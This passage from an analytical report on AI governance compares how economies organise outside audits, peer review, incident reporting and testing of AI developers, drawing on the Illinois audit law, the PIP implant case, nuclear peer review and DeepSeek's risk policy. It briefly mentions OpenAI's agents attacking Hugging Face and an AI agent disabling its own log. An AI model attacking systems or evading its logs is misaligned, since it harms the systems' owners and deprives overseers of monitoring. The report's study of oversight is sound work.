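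Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly in the new one. National institutions cannot explain that difference, since the firms, the courts and the regulator were the same. However, the researchers changed several things together, so the experiment is weak evidence about which change mattered most. Auditing in Gujarat was also already dishonest, and a country with honest auditors would have less to gain.

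Calder's yearly audit, which costs €3 million, can illustrate the auditor's problem. Suppose the audit firm makes €0.5 million a year in profit from Calder and expects to keep the work for six more years, for a total of €3 million. Reporting a serious failure honestly raises the chance of losing Calder by 50 percentage points, which costs the firm €1.5 million in expected profit. A false clean report has a 2 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost €30 million in damages and lost clients, so its expected cost is €0.6 million. These figures are invented.

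| Arrangement | Cost of an honest bad report | Expected cost of a false clean report | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder chooses the auditor, no re-checks | €1.5 million | €0.6 million | False report |
| Regulator assigns the auditor | €0 | €0.6 million | Honest report |
| Calder chooses, one audit in five re-checked | €1.5 million | €6 million | Honest report |
| Both changes | €0 | €6 million | Honest report |

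In this example, either change is enough. Re-checking may be more practical for AI, because a regulator that picks at random from two or three qualified firms will often pick the same one again, and firms may still hope to sell Calder other services.

### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

Established inspection bodies can have the same problem. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. About 300,000 women in some 65 countries received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection body, had certified PIP's quality system as a notified body, which under European law is a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess products or their makers.

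TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP hid the industrial silicone before they came. The auditors mainly examined PIP's procedures and documents and did not test the implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, when they found drums of the wrong material in the factory yard. An American FDA inspector had visited the factory in 2000 and found serious faults in how it made a different implant.

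The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body did not have to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records unless it had evidence of a problem. German courts rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland. French courts issued conflicting rulings for years, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found the company negligent. TÜV Rheinland faced different liability in Germany and France for the same certificate, even though both countries applied the same European directive.

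The EU now requires auditors to make a surprise visit to medical device makers at least once every five years. This corrects a weakness in the rules rather than in Germany's institutions. Members of the old boiler association ran boilers next to their own offices, so a bad inspector endangered them and the association had a reason to be strict. TÜV Rheinland was a company selling certificates to a foreign breast implant maker, and the women who bore the risk were not TÜV members.

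### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

American nuclear power companies have run an association-style audit for more than 45 years. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watches the operators work, and grades the plant from 1 to 5.

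The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant grades out of public view but shares them with all the chief executives at a yearly meeting, so each one knows whose plant came last. The industry's joint insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. A federal regulator with the power to close plants stands behind INPO. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years. When the owner's recovery plan fell short, INPO's president took the matter to the company's board, and the company's top two executives left.

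Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that peer review worked because every nuclear company knew that one more accident anywhere could end the whole industry. This strong motive arose in the United States, the most market-based economy on Hall and Gingerich's index. Frontier AI developers may soon share it, since a catastrophe at one laboratory would probably bring strict rules for all.

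Frontier developers do not share the other conditions under which the nuclear industry set up INPO, its safety institute. Nuclear companies were mostly regional monopolies, so they could discuss their mistakes without losing customers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission urged oil companies to set up a similar institute, but warned that they were competitors with secrets to protect. It also warned against putting the institute inside the industry's lobbying association, but the industry put it there anyway. Frontier developers also compete with each other and have secrets to protect, which makes them closer to oil companies than to nuclear operators.

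Japan, a coordinated economy with strong associations, had a weaker form of peer review in its nuclear industry. The industry set up a network for peer reviews in 1999, after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, and replaced it in 2005 with the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute. Neither body had much power over its members. In 2002 the largest operator, TEPCO, admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. A parliamentary commission later blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

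In November 2012 the industry founded the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, modelled on INPO. It grades plants, reports to the chief executives, and expects them to act on its recommendations. Japan also created a more independent regulator that year. Most of the country's reactors then stood idle for years, so the institute has had little chance to show whether it will confront a member as INPO did over Peach Bottom. Japan's record counts against the prediction that associations make audits work in coordinated economies. Although long-term ties can make it easier to share information, they can also make it harder to criticise a colleague.

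### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. The requirement covers developers with yearly revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it.

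The auditor must have worked with people who understand frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any material failure to comply, assess the developer's internal controls, list the people who conducted the audit, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

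The text leaves the developer with a good deal of control.

- **Choice of auditor.** The developer picks the firm and can pick a different one the next year. The audit section includes no random assignment, no re-checks and no limit on how long a firm may keep the same client. Whether a "financial interest" covers a firm that also sells the developer other services is unclear.
- **Access.** The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. This protects secrets, but it also makes it harder for anyone to check the auditors' work later.
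- **Redactions.** The developer decides what to remove on grounds of trade secrets, security or public safety, though it must describe each type of redaction and give a reason. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The regulator may therefore know little more than the public.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the audit as a check on compliance with the whole law. The statute's audit covers only the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in another section. An auditor would check that Calder has a process for handling incidents, but would not have to check that it reported every one. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 disclosures in California's complaint against OpenAI suggests that an outside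 count of incidents would be among the most useful things an auditor could supply.

The law does make it harder for a company to pass an audit by quietly weakening its own policy. If Calder replaced "within a day" with "promptly" in its alert policy, it would have to publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, another law firm's note, puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a company with revenues above $500 million, so publicity will probably matter more than the fine.

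American companies are also worried again that audit records could be used against them in court. The law firm Cooley warns that reports could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to consider in advance which parts of an audit might be legally privileged. Routing an audit through lawyers may make the report more careful but less useful.

### Three states, one set of laws

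California and New York require much the same frameworks and incident reports as Illinois, but not the audit. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the three laws appear intentionally coordinated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

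| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit of the developer | No | No | From 2028 |
| State rules for who may audit | Registry and approved organisations | None | Conditions in the audit law, no registry |
| Disclosure statement and fees | No | Yes | Yes |

AEI's argument for transparency is reasonable for rules on how developers must build models. It is less persuasive against audits like the one in Illinois, because that audit checks whether a company did what it had promised, and the company can update the promise as the technology changes.

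On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on the regulation of AI auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also consult working groups on standards. The companion law, AB 1405, covers the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It forbids anyone who has not registered to offer or conduct an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that testified on the California bills.

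*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "new audit requirements", but these apply to auditors. No California law requires developers to have an audit, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the verification framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

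An early version of the bill would have given developers a strong reason to have their models certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's successive drafts, shows that courts in injury lawsuits would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the person suing proved otherwise. German companies use ISO 9000 to limit their liability in a similar way, and the presumption would have relied on the threat of lawsuits, the support most readily available in a litigious liberal economy. The risk was that developers would have looked for the most lenient certifier to get this protection. Legislators removed the presumption, so the bill now provides a list of approved auditors but gives developers no obvious reason to hire one.

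Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, so an audit that Illinois requires may take place in San Francisco, and the auditor would then presumably need to register in California. According to the Transparency Coalition, Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027. None of the three states has created a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress set up after Enron's collapse to inspect financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

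### Europe's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act applies the notified-body system to some AI products. If a medical device or a lift already needs an outside assessment, that assessment also covers its AI component. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body unless the maker follows harmonised European standards. The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025. These bodies have had little to assess because the main deadlines are now December 2027 and August 2028, and the standards are unfinished.

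German inspection companies have prepared to audit AI. Several TÜV companies jointly run the TÜV AI.Lab in Berlin, which develops methods for testing AI products. Dekra, another inspection company, and the accountants PwC set up a firm called CertifAI with the city of Hamburg. This fits the prediction that established bodies in a coordinated economy would take on AI. But the prediction also requires a negotiated standard, which nobody has finished. The German firms have moved towards products that contain AI, such as machines and medical devices, where they already have customers, rather than frontier models, which hardly any German company builds.

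Europe does have one system that resembles the Illinois audit. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo a yearly independent audit of how they manage risks to society, and Cooley cites it as a forerunner of the Illinois law. The platforms hire and pay the auditors, and in the early rounds most of them chose large accountancy firms. Those firms know how to check whether a company followed a procedure, but fewer of them can judge whether an AI agent might disable its own log.

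### Testing bodies in China

Chinese developers deal mainly with official testers, such as the cyberspace offices and CAICT, which also issues certificates. No Chinese law so far requires a yearly outside audit of frontier developers' safety practices.

China does require audits in a neighbouring field, data protection. Under 2025 rules from the Cyberspace Administration, companies that hold personal data on more than 10 million people must audit how they protect it at least every two years. They can do this themselves or hire a professional firm, and the regulator can order an outside audit if it finds serious risks. The same firm cannot audit a company more than three times in a row, a limit that Illinois does not have.

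The 2025 rules partly contradict the prediction that audit in a state-led economy becomes state inspection, because private firms can compete for the work. But regulators decide when an outside audit is compulsory and receive the results, so the public cannot tell whether any auditor has reported a serious failure and kept the client. Vietnam, where the state also plays a large economic role, requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment, according to Cooley. State-led economies can therefore adopt audits, but it is unknown whether an auditor there can criticise a favoured company.

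### Where the auditors are

Several organisations do parts of the work of auditing AI developers. Bramwell's (2026) column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Brundage and colleagues sort what these organisations can offer into four assurance levels. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, outsiders rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge one system. At level 2, which they recommend soon for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and assess the whole company. At levels 3 and 4, auditors take steadily less on trust, until they can rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do for technical and organisational reasons. The Illinois law does not specify a level and asks only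 for "generally accepted" auditing standards, which frontier AI does not have.

Existing auditors are concentrated in two liberal economies, the United States and Britain. Of the organisations whose staff contributed to the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, METR, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company are in the San Francisco Bay Area, UL Solutions is near Chicago, and Apollo Research is in London. SaferAI, in Paris, is the main exception. This list is only a rough guide to the market, but the pattern still seems to hold in December 2026. The new audit laws and licensing plans are American, and the German firms mostly work on products.

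Proximity to developers explains where auditors are based at least as well as the type of economy does. Auditors need staff who understand frontier models, and those people mostly live near the labs. State policy could spread auditors out a little. The Transparency Coalition thinks Virginia's large government technology industry could make the state a good place for new audit firms.

Insurance may be the American route to lasting audits, as it was for boilers. UL Solutions grew out of a laboratory that fire insurers began to support in the 1890s. The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a standard and tests, which is close to Hartford's original business. But Hartford could estimate losses from thousands of similar boilers and frequent explosions. An insurer of frontier developers has a handful of clients and no record of catastrophes, and a single catastrophe could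 cost more than all the premiums it had collected. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked regulators to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. If regulators allow this, developers may have to buy separate cover, which would help auditors only if the new insurers require an audit.

A more basic difficulty, according to researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, is that people still disagree about which AI risks matter most and how they might arise. Boiler inspectors in 1866 didn't have this problem, because they knew what an explosion looked like. Illinois law settles part of the disagreement by defining a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

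### Who talks to the auditors

Auditors learn a great deal from employees, and a dispute at OpenAI that followed METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in has raised the question of what employees may tell them. At the start of October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's account that three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had broken company protocols.

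Both sides set out their positions on 9 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI attributed the firings to a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

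Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers said in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers also warned that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

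Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an investigator could still pass on information that a policy protects, and a company could enforce such a policy selectively against staff who annoyed it. OpenAI has the evidence that would settle the matter but has not published it. Either way, other OpenAI employees now know that contact with an outside investigator can end in dismissal, and few of them can tell which contact is allowed, which will make an auditor's next interview harder.

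Engineers in Gujarat could measure the smoke from a factory chimney on their own, but an auditor of a frontier developer often needs an insider to explain which logs exist and which alerts people ignore. The company can therefore influence the audit through what its staff dare to say, as well as by choosing and paying the auditor.

Staff moves are another problem for independence. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, calls for a stronger system of outside assessment in California. By the time it appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to the state office that receives incident reports and another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected their work, and organizations in a small field have to draw on the same experts. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues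 therefore recommend waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and developers, in either direction.

The audit section of the Illinois law has no waiting period. It gives auditors a right to materials, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but does not mention interviews with staff. The law separately protects whistleblowers, but an engineer who answers an auditor's question may not think of that as whistleblowing, and may not want to rely on a court to decide whether it is. The legislature could add a sentence protecting anyone who answers an auditor honestly before the first audits in 2028.

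## Explanations other than the type of economy

China's filing system and America's voluntary testing may differ for reasons unrelated to how companies raise money or train staff. Most frontier developers work in those two countries, governments copy one another, and elections and accidents change policy. Five such explanations compete with the fit argument.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What the fit argument predicts instead |
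|---|---|---|
| Where frontier developers are based | Governments treat AI companies more gently once they have one at home | Policy stays much the same while national institutions do |
| Foreign market rules | Developers everywhere follow the rules of a large, strict market | Developers keep up what their home institutions support |
| Income and state capacity | Richer countries with stronger administrations do more of everything | Rich liberal and rich coordinated economies rely on different practices |
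| Shocks | Countries of all types adopt practices at the same time, after a scare | Countries of different types keep different practices once the scare has passed |
| Party politics | Practices change when the government changes | Practices with institutional support survive elections |

Most of these explanations are about why a country adopts a practice, while the fit argument is about whether the practice lasts. A scare could lead ten countries to start incident reporting, and national institutions could then determine which three continue it. The evidence so far is mostly about adoption, so it can only partly undermine the fit argument.

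### How governments influence each other

In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book on the spread of markets and democracy, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons distinguish four ways one government's choice affects another's. Under coercion, a powerful country or international body imposes a policy. Under competition, a government adopts a policy to avoid losing trade or investment to a rival. Under learning, it adopts a policy it has seen work elsewhere. Under emulation, it adopts what respected countries or experts consider the right thing to do, without much evidence that it works.

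Studies in the book tested these channels on subjects such as corporate tax, privatisation, investment treaties and women's rights. They found strong support for competition and emulation but little for coercion or learning. Competition mattered most where investors could see a direct link between a policy and their returns. After the United States reformed its corporate tax in 1986, for example, other rich countries followed. Emulation mattered more where the effects were unclear. Good results abroad encouraged governments to cut their public workforces, but bad results did not deter them.

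If the same holds for AI, government testing institutes should spread by emulation, because their achievements are hard to measure. This seems to have happened. Britain and the United States launched theirs in November 2023, Japan followed three months later, and Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own. By then, the first institutes had produced few results for the others to learn from.

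Coercion deserves more weight for AI than it had in the book. Many of the book's tests of coercion looked at International Monetary Fund loans, which rarely came with conditions on political reform. But the contributors who studied cross-border investment found a strong link between joining the European Union and opening up to foreign capital, which the EU required. The AI Act works the same way on member states. Coercion can also push against safety rules. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a February 2025 executive order in which President Trump planned tariffs in response to foreign digital rules that burden American companies.

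### Home developers

Kraus also describes how France changed its position on general-purpose AI models. In 2022 it proposed extending the AI Act to cover them. In June 2023 the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, argued for lighter rules and warned that compliance costs could kill the company. By the end of the year France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models.

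French finance, training and labour relations changed little in those 18 months, so the type of economy cannot explain France's change of position. Mistral's growth may well explain it, although Italy took the same position without a comparable company. The Act still kept its rules for general-purpose models, so having a domestic developer seems to have affected France's negotiating position more than the final law.

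Audit requirements differ among American states. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of frontier developers. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the law he signed in 2025 left the audit out. Illinois, where no leading frontier developer has its headquarters, now requires one. This difference is consistent with governments going easier on companies that employ many of their voters. But Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill, so the explanation may instead be that developers became more willing to accept audits between 2024 and 2026.

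In Ireland, this explanation is hard to separate from the fit argument. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that tech companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of European data law. Ireland is a liberal economy and hosts the European headquarters of many of those companies, and either fact could explain a lenient regulator. Comparing Ireland with a coordinated economy that hosts similar companies would help separate the two, but no good match exists.

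The location of developers does not fully explain which countries set up government institutes. Japan and Germany have done so even though they have few frontier developers, if any.

### The Brussels effect

The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow strict European rules worldwide because making separate products for different markets costs too much. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which moved to USB-C chargers everywhere after the EU required them.

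A hypothetical example shows when this should happen. Suppose European law requires stricter safeguards for Calder 3, and Calder earns €100 million a year in Europe. Adding the safeguards costs €10 million. Maintaining a separate European version costs another €15 million, while using the strict version everywhere loses Calder €5 million of business outside Europe.

| Calder's choice | Cost (€ million) |
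|---|---|
| Leave Europe | 100 |
| Strict version in Europe only | 10 + 15 = 25 |
| Strict version everywhere | 10 + 5 = 15 |

Calder uses the strict version everywhere. If customers outside Europe disliked the safeguards enough to cost Calder €30 million, a single version would cost €40 million, and Calder would maintain two instead.

The three safety practices should therefore spread from Europe to different degrees. A test of a model's dangerous abilities applies wherever that model is used, so a developer that tests for Europe has largely tested for everyone. An audit of the whole company also covers work done outside Europe, though the company can limit who reads the report. Incident reports are the easiest to confine to Europe, because Calder can file a report in Brussels without sending it to anyone in Washington.

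Lancieri and colleagues doubt that a Brussels effect for AI will appear in the short to medium term. They expect governments to insist on their own rules for matters they consider strategic, and they note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe. They wrote in 2025, before the European Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which makes a strong Brussels effect less likely for those systems.

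Still, something similar is happening with companies' written policies. In November 2025, METR (2025) published a safety framework text that combines passages derived from California's SB 53 with methods for meeting the European Code of Practice. A developer that uses one document for both will have the same policy in the EU and California, whatever type of economy each has.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. All four come from the same liberal economy and sell into the same European market, so neither the type of economy nor the market rule explains the difference. At the time, Meta published the weights of its main models, which may have made it harder to keep a European version separate.

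New York and Illinois followed California without foreign pressure. Their laws look like emulation, since legislators copied much of an existing text before it had a record of success. Competition for investment would have discouraged such laws. Older evidence gives more support to foreign pressure as an explanation, since trade ties were among the most robust predictors of ISO 9000 certificates.

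### Income and state capacity

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, is the broadest comparison of the arrangements that the three practices need. It grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Each indicator has five possible grades, and the two highest count as "relatively stable arrangements".

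| Indicator | Countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds, or 16 |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40 per cent, so at least 10 |
| Adversarial testing, system evaluation and safety auditing | Fewer than 40 per cent, so at most 9 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter, or 6 |

The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones, which partly supports the income explanation. However, the three poorer countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) were about level overall with the upper-middle-income group, which includes China and Brazil, so readiness does not rise steadily with income. The order of the practices also fits Meyer and Rowan's idea that a practice is easier to adopt when a document is enough to show it. Incident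 reporting earned a high grade only if a country had published records of actual cases.

The obvious test of the fit argument is to sort the 24 countries by type of economy, but this cannot be done with the published results, which are grouped by income and deliberately omit overall country scores and rankings. Running the test would require deciding how to combine the grades for single indicators.

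Even then the test would be weak. The clearest liberal economies in the sample (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and the clearest coordinated ones (Germany and Japan) are all rich, while China is upper-middle-income, so a gap between China and the others could come from income or from the type of economy. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might help separate the two, because they are rich and their governments direct much of the economy. The paper also counts EU law as national law for France, Germany and Italy, which hides some of the differences between those three.

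Every member of the writing group works for a Chinese institution or for the conference itself, although one of the three project leaders is at Cambridge and contributors include Western organisations such as SaferAI as well as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. The group was therefore assessing its own government's arrangements, and some indicators suit those arrangements. For example, requiring companies to file AI services with the state counts towards a good grade for controlling deployment. The method limits this problem somewhat, because each grade rests on yes-or-no facts and published criteria.

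A stronger state may also make AI failures less visible. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, studied whether the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports and other public sources, had recorded any incident in each of ten rich democracies in each year from 2016 to 2024. The main measure of state capacity was a UN index, running from 0 to 1, of how far a government has moved its services online. A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident that year (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498).

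Niu rightly treats this as a plausibility check. The data contain only 80 country-years, and the UN publishes the index every second year, so there are even fewer independent observations. In a stricter version of the test, only six countries provided any information. The result is also ambiguous, because a capable administration may prevent failures or may handle them internally so that journalists never hear of them. Niu finds the second explanation plausible and points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a highly digital administration wrongly accused families of fraud for years before the public understood what was happening.

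Niu's study cannot test the fit argument, because its sample includes no state-led economy and its country fixed effects absorb lasting national traits, as they did in the study of ISO 9000 in 85 countries. But it does give a reason for caution in interpreting the figure that a quarter of countries have stable incident reporting. A low number of reports from a country without such a system is almost no evidence of how safe its AI is.

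### What the comparisons measure

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) sets out a method for scoring official policy in seven countries and the EU. Evaluators score each jurisdiction's laws, strategies, budgets and guidance as a whole on 25 criteria, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), and must cite a provision for each score. The paper does not yet score any jurisdiction in full. It gives one example for legal force, in which the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each receive a 5 and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework a 2.

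The eight economies can still be sorted by type, but the result depends on what one counts. The United States and Britain, the two liberal economies in the set, have no comprehensive national AI law, but neither does China, which spreads its rules over several instruments. China differs clearly from the two liberal economies if one counts binding duties on public AI services instead. Japan and South Korea both have general AI laws, but Japan's has no fines for private companies.

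The clusters of national strategies that Antoine and Chalmers found cut across the types of economy. They also fit poorly with the Brussels effect, because EU members appear in all four clusters. Italy is grouped with the United States, for example, while Estonia and Greece are grouped with China, so a common EU law has not given members common priorities. Antoine and Chalmers also measured how much each text stresses delivery, such as growth, public services and data infrastructure, and China and Scotland scored almost the same.

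| Comparison | Coverage | What it measures | Bearing on type of economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | Laws and institutions, with some records of official action | No published sort by type |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | 7 countries and the EU | Official documents, not yet scored in full | Depends on what one counts |
| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 countries | The wording of national strategies | Clusters cut across the types |
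| Niu | 10 rich democracies | Whether a public database recorded an AI failure | Cannot test it |

None of them measures what companies do. A country could have a good law, a strategy that discusses ethics at length and a clean incident record while its developers ignored every audit. The first two come closest to a fair test of adoption, but governments that publish a lot still score better on them.

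### Shocks

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a shock because it showed many governments at the same time what AI could do. Within about a year, the G7 countries had agreed a code of conduct for developers, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and China had issued binding rules for generative AI. Governments in liberal, coordinated and state-led economies all acted in the same period, as the shock explanation predicts.

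Interest then also faded in several types of economy. Kraus notes that the G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". In the same period, Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in the AI Act, Britain kept postponing legislation, and Japan passed a law to promote AI. If institutions determined what survives a scare, we would expect some countries to have held firm while others retreated. But these changes were in laws and speeches, and the testing institutes kept working.

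The best-known incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, can explain California's lawsuit but not the federal testing order or the Illinois audit law. Trump signed the order on 2 June and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, both before the attack.

Countries also responded differently to older shocks. Thalidomide did far more harm in West Germany than in the United States, yet strict drug approval came much sooner in the United States, which already had an experienced agency. A shock can make governments want to act, but what they can do quickly depends on the institutions they have.

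### American policy since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies that trained the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues describe how he then issued an order to remove barriers to AI development and, in July 2025, a plan with more than 90 actions to speed it up. In June 2026, less than 17 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump created a new testing policy, a voluntary review of the most capable models before release.

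The United States was a liberal market economy throughout, so its type of economy cannot explain either step.

Party politics explains the first step well. Republicans had criticised the Biden order, and Kraus reports that some in the party saw "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. Party politics does not explain the second step, the new order on cyberattacks, because the same president took both steps. The most likely cause is that models had become much better at cyberattacks by 2026. Party may still have shaped which risks the administration took seriously, since national security agencies have more influence with a Republican administration than campaigners against bias do.

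A Conservative government founded Britain's AI testing institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the Trump administration dropped "Safety" from the name of the American institute. A centre-left government and a Republican one made nearly the same change, which looks more like emulation or competition than party politics.

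The three states with laws on frontier developers (California, New York and Illinois) all have Democratic governors, which supports the party explanation. But Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, signed one of the first major state AI laws in 2024 and supported a federal ban on such laws a year later.

One part of American practice survived the change of president, as the federal institute kept testing models by agreement with developers. This gives some support to the fit argument, because agreements between a public body and a few companies suit a liberal economy better than a licence would. But it is a single case, and the developers had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

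### Form and timing

These comparisons suggest that the type of economy may explain the form a practice takes better than its timing. If type governed timing, economies of the same type should act together. Britain and the United States opened their institutes at about the same time, but Japan's opened three months later and Germany's about two years after Japan's. Duties for developers of large models took effect in the EU in August 2025 and in both California and South Korea in January 2026, although the three have little in common as economies.

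The type of economy better explains the form that safety practices take. Britain and the United States test by agreement, Japan publishes guides without penalties, and China requires companies to file with a state office. One could have guessed most of this from the definitions of the types. Yet Illinois requires an audit by law, and the American government shut down Fable 5 without a statute that clearly allowed it. Biden's order also required companies in the United States, the most market-based economy of all, to report test results for 15 months.

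Other explanations can also account for some of the cases that the type of economy explains. The British and American institutes started together and test many of the same companies, so they had reason to settle on the same arrangement. China's filing system grew out of its existing control of online content. Based on half a dozen cases, the type of economy seems to explain the form of safety practices modestly better than the other explanations do, but it has almost no advantage in explaining their timing.

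### DeepSeek's risk policy

If state-led institutions shape what companies do, a Chinese developer's safety policy should resemble what Chinese officials ask for. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, the developer of some of China's best-known open models, published a summary of a policy on "systemic risk". Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four risks the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account.

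DeepSeek assigns each new model to a tier in each risk area by comparing it with models already available:

- **L1.** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after a safety assessment.
- **L2.** It matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed models. DeepSeek analyses it against set limits, adds safeguards, and needs approval from an internal ethics committee to publish the weights.
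- **L3.** It matches or beats the best models of any kind. The committee can approve publication only if the remaining risk is well short of the limits.

The committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, law and product. DeepSeek also tests every model it plans to publish with its website's protective filters turned off, because people who download the weights do not get those filters.

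A model's level depends on how it compares with other models, so a rival's release can lower it. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes an open model that scores 70, the same DeepSeek model becomes L1 and no longer needs approval. This is partly reasonable, because publishing a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is available. But if every open developer used the same rule, each release would loosen the limits on the next.

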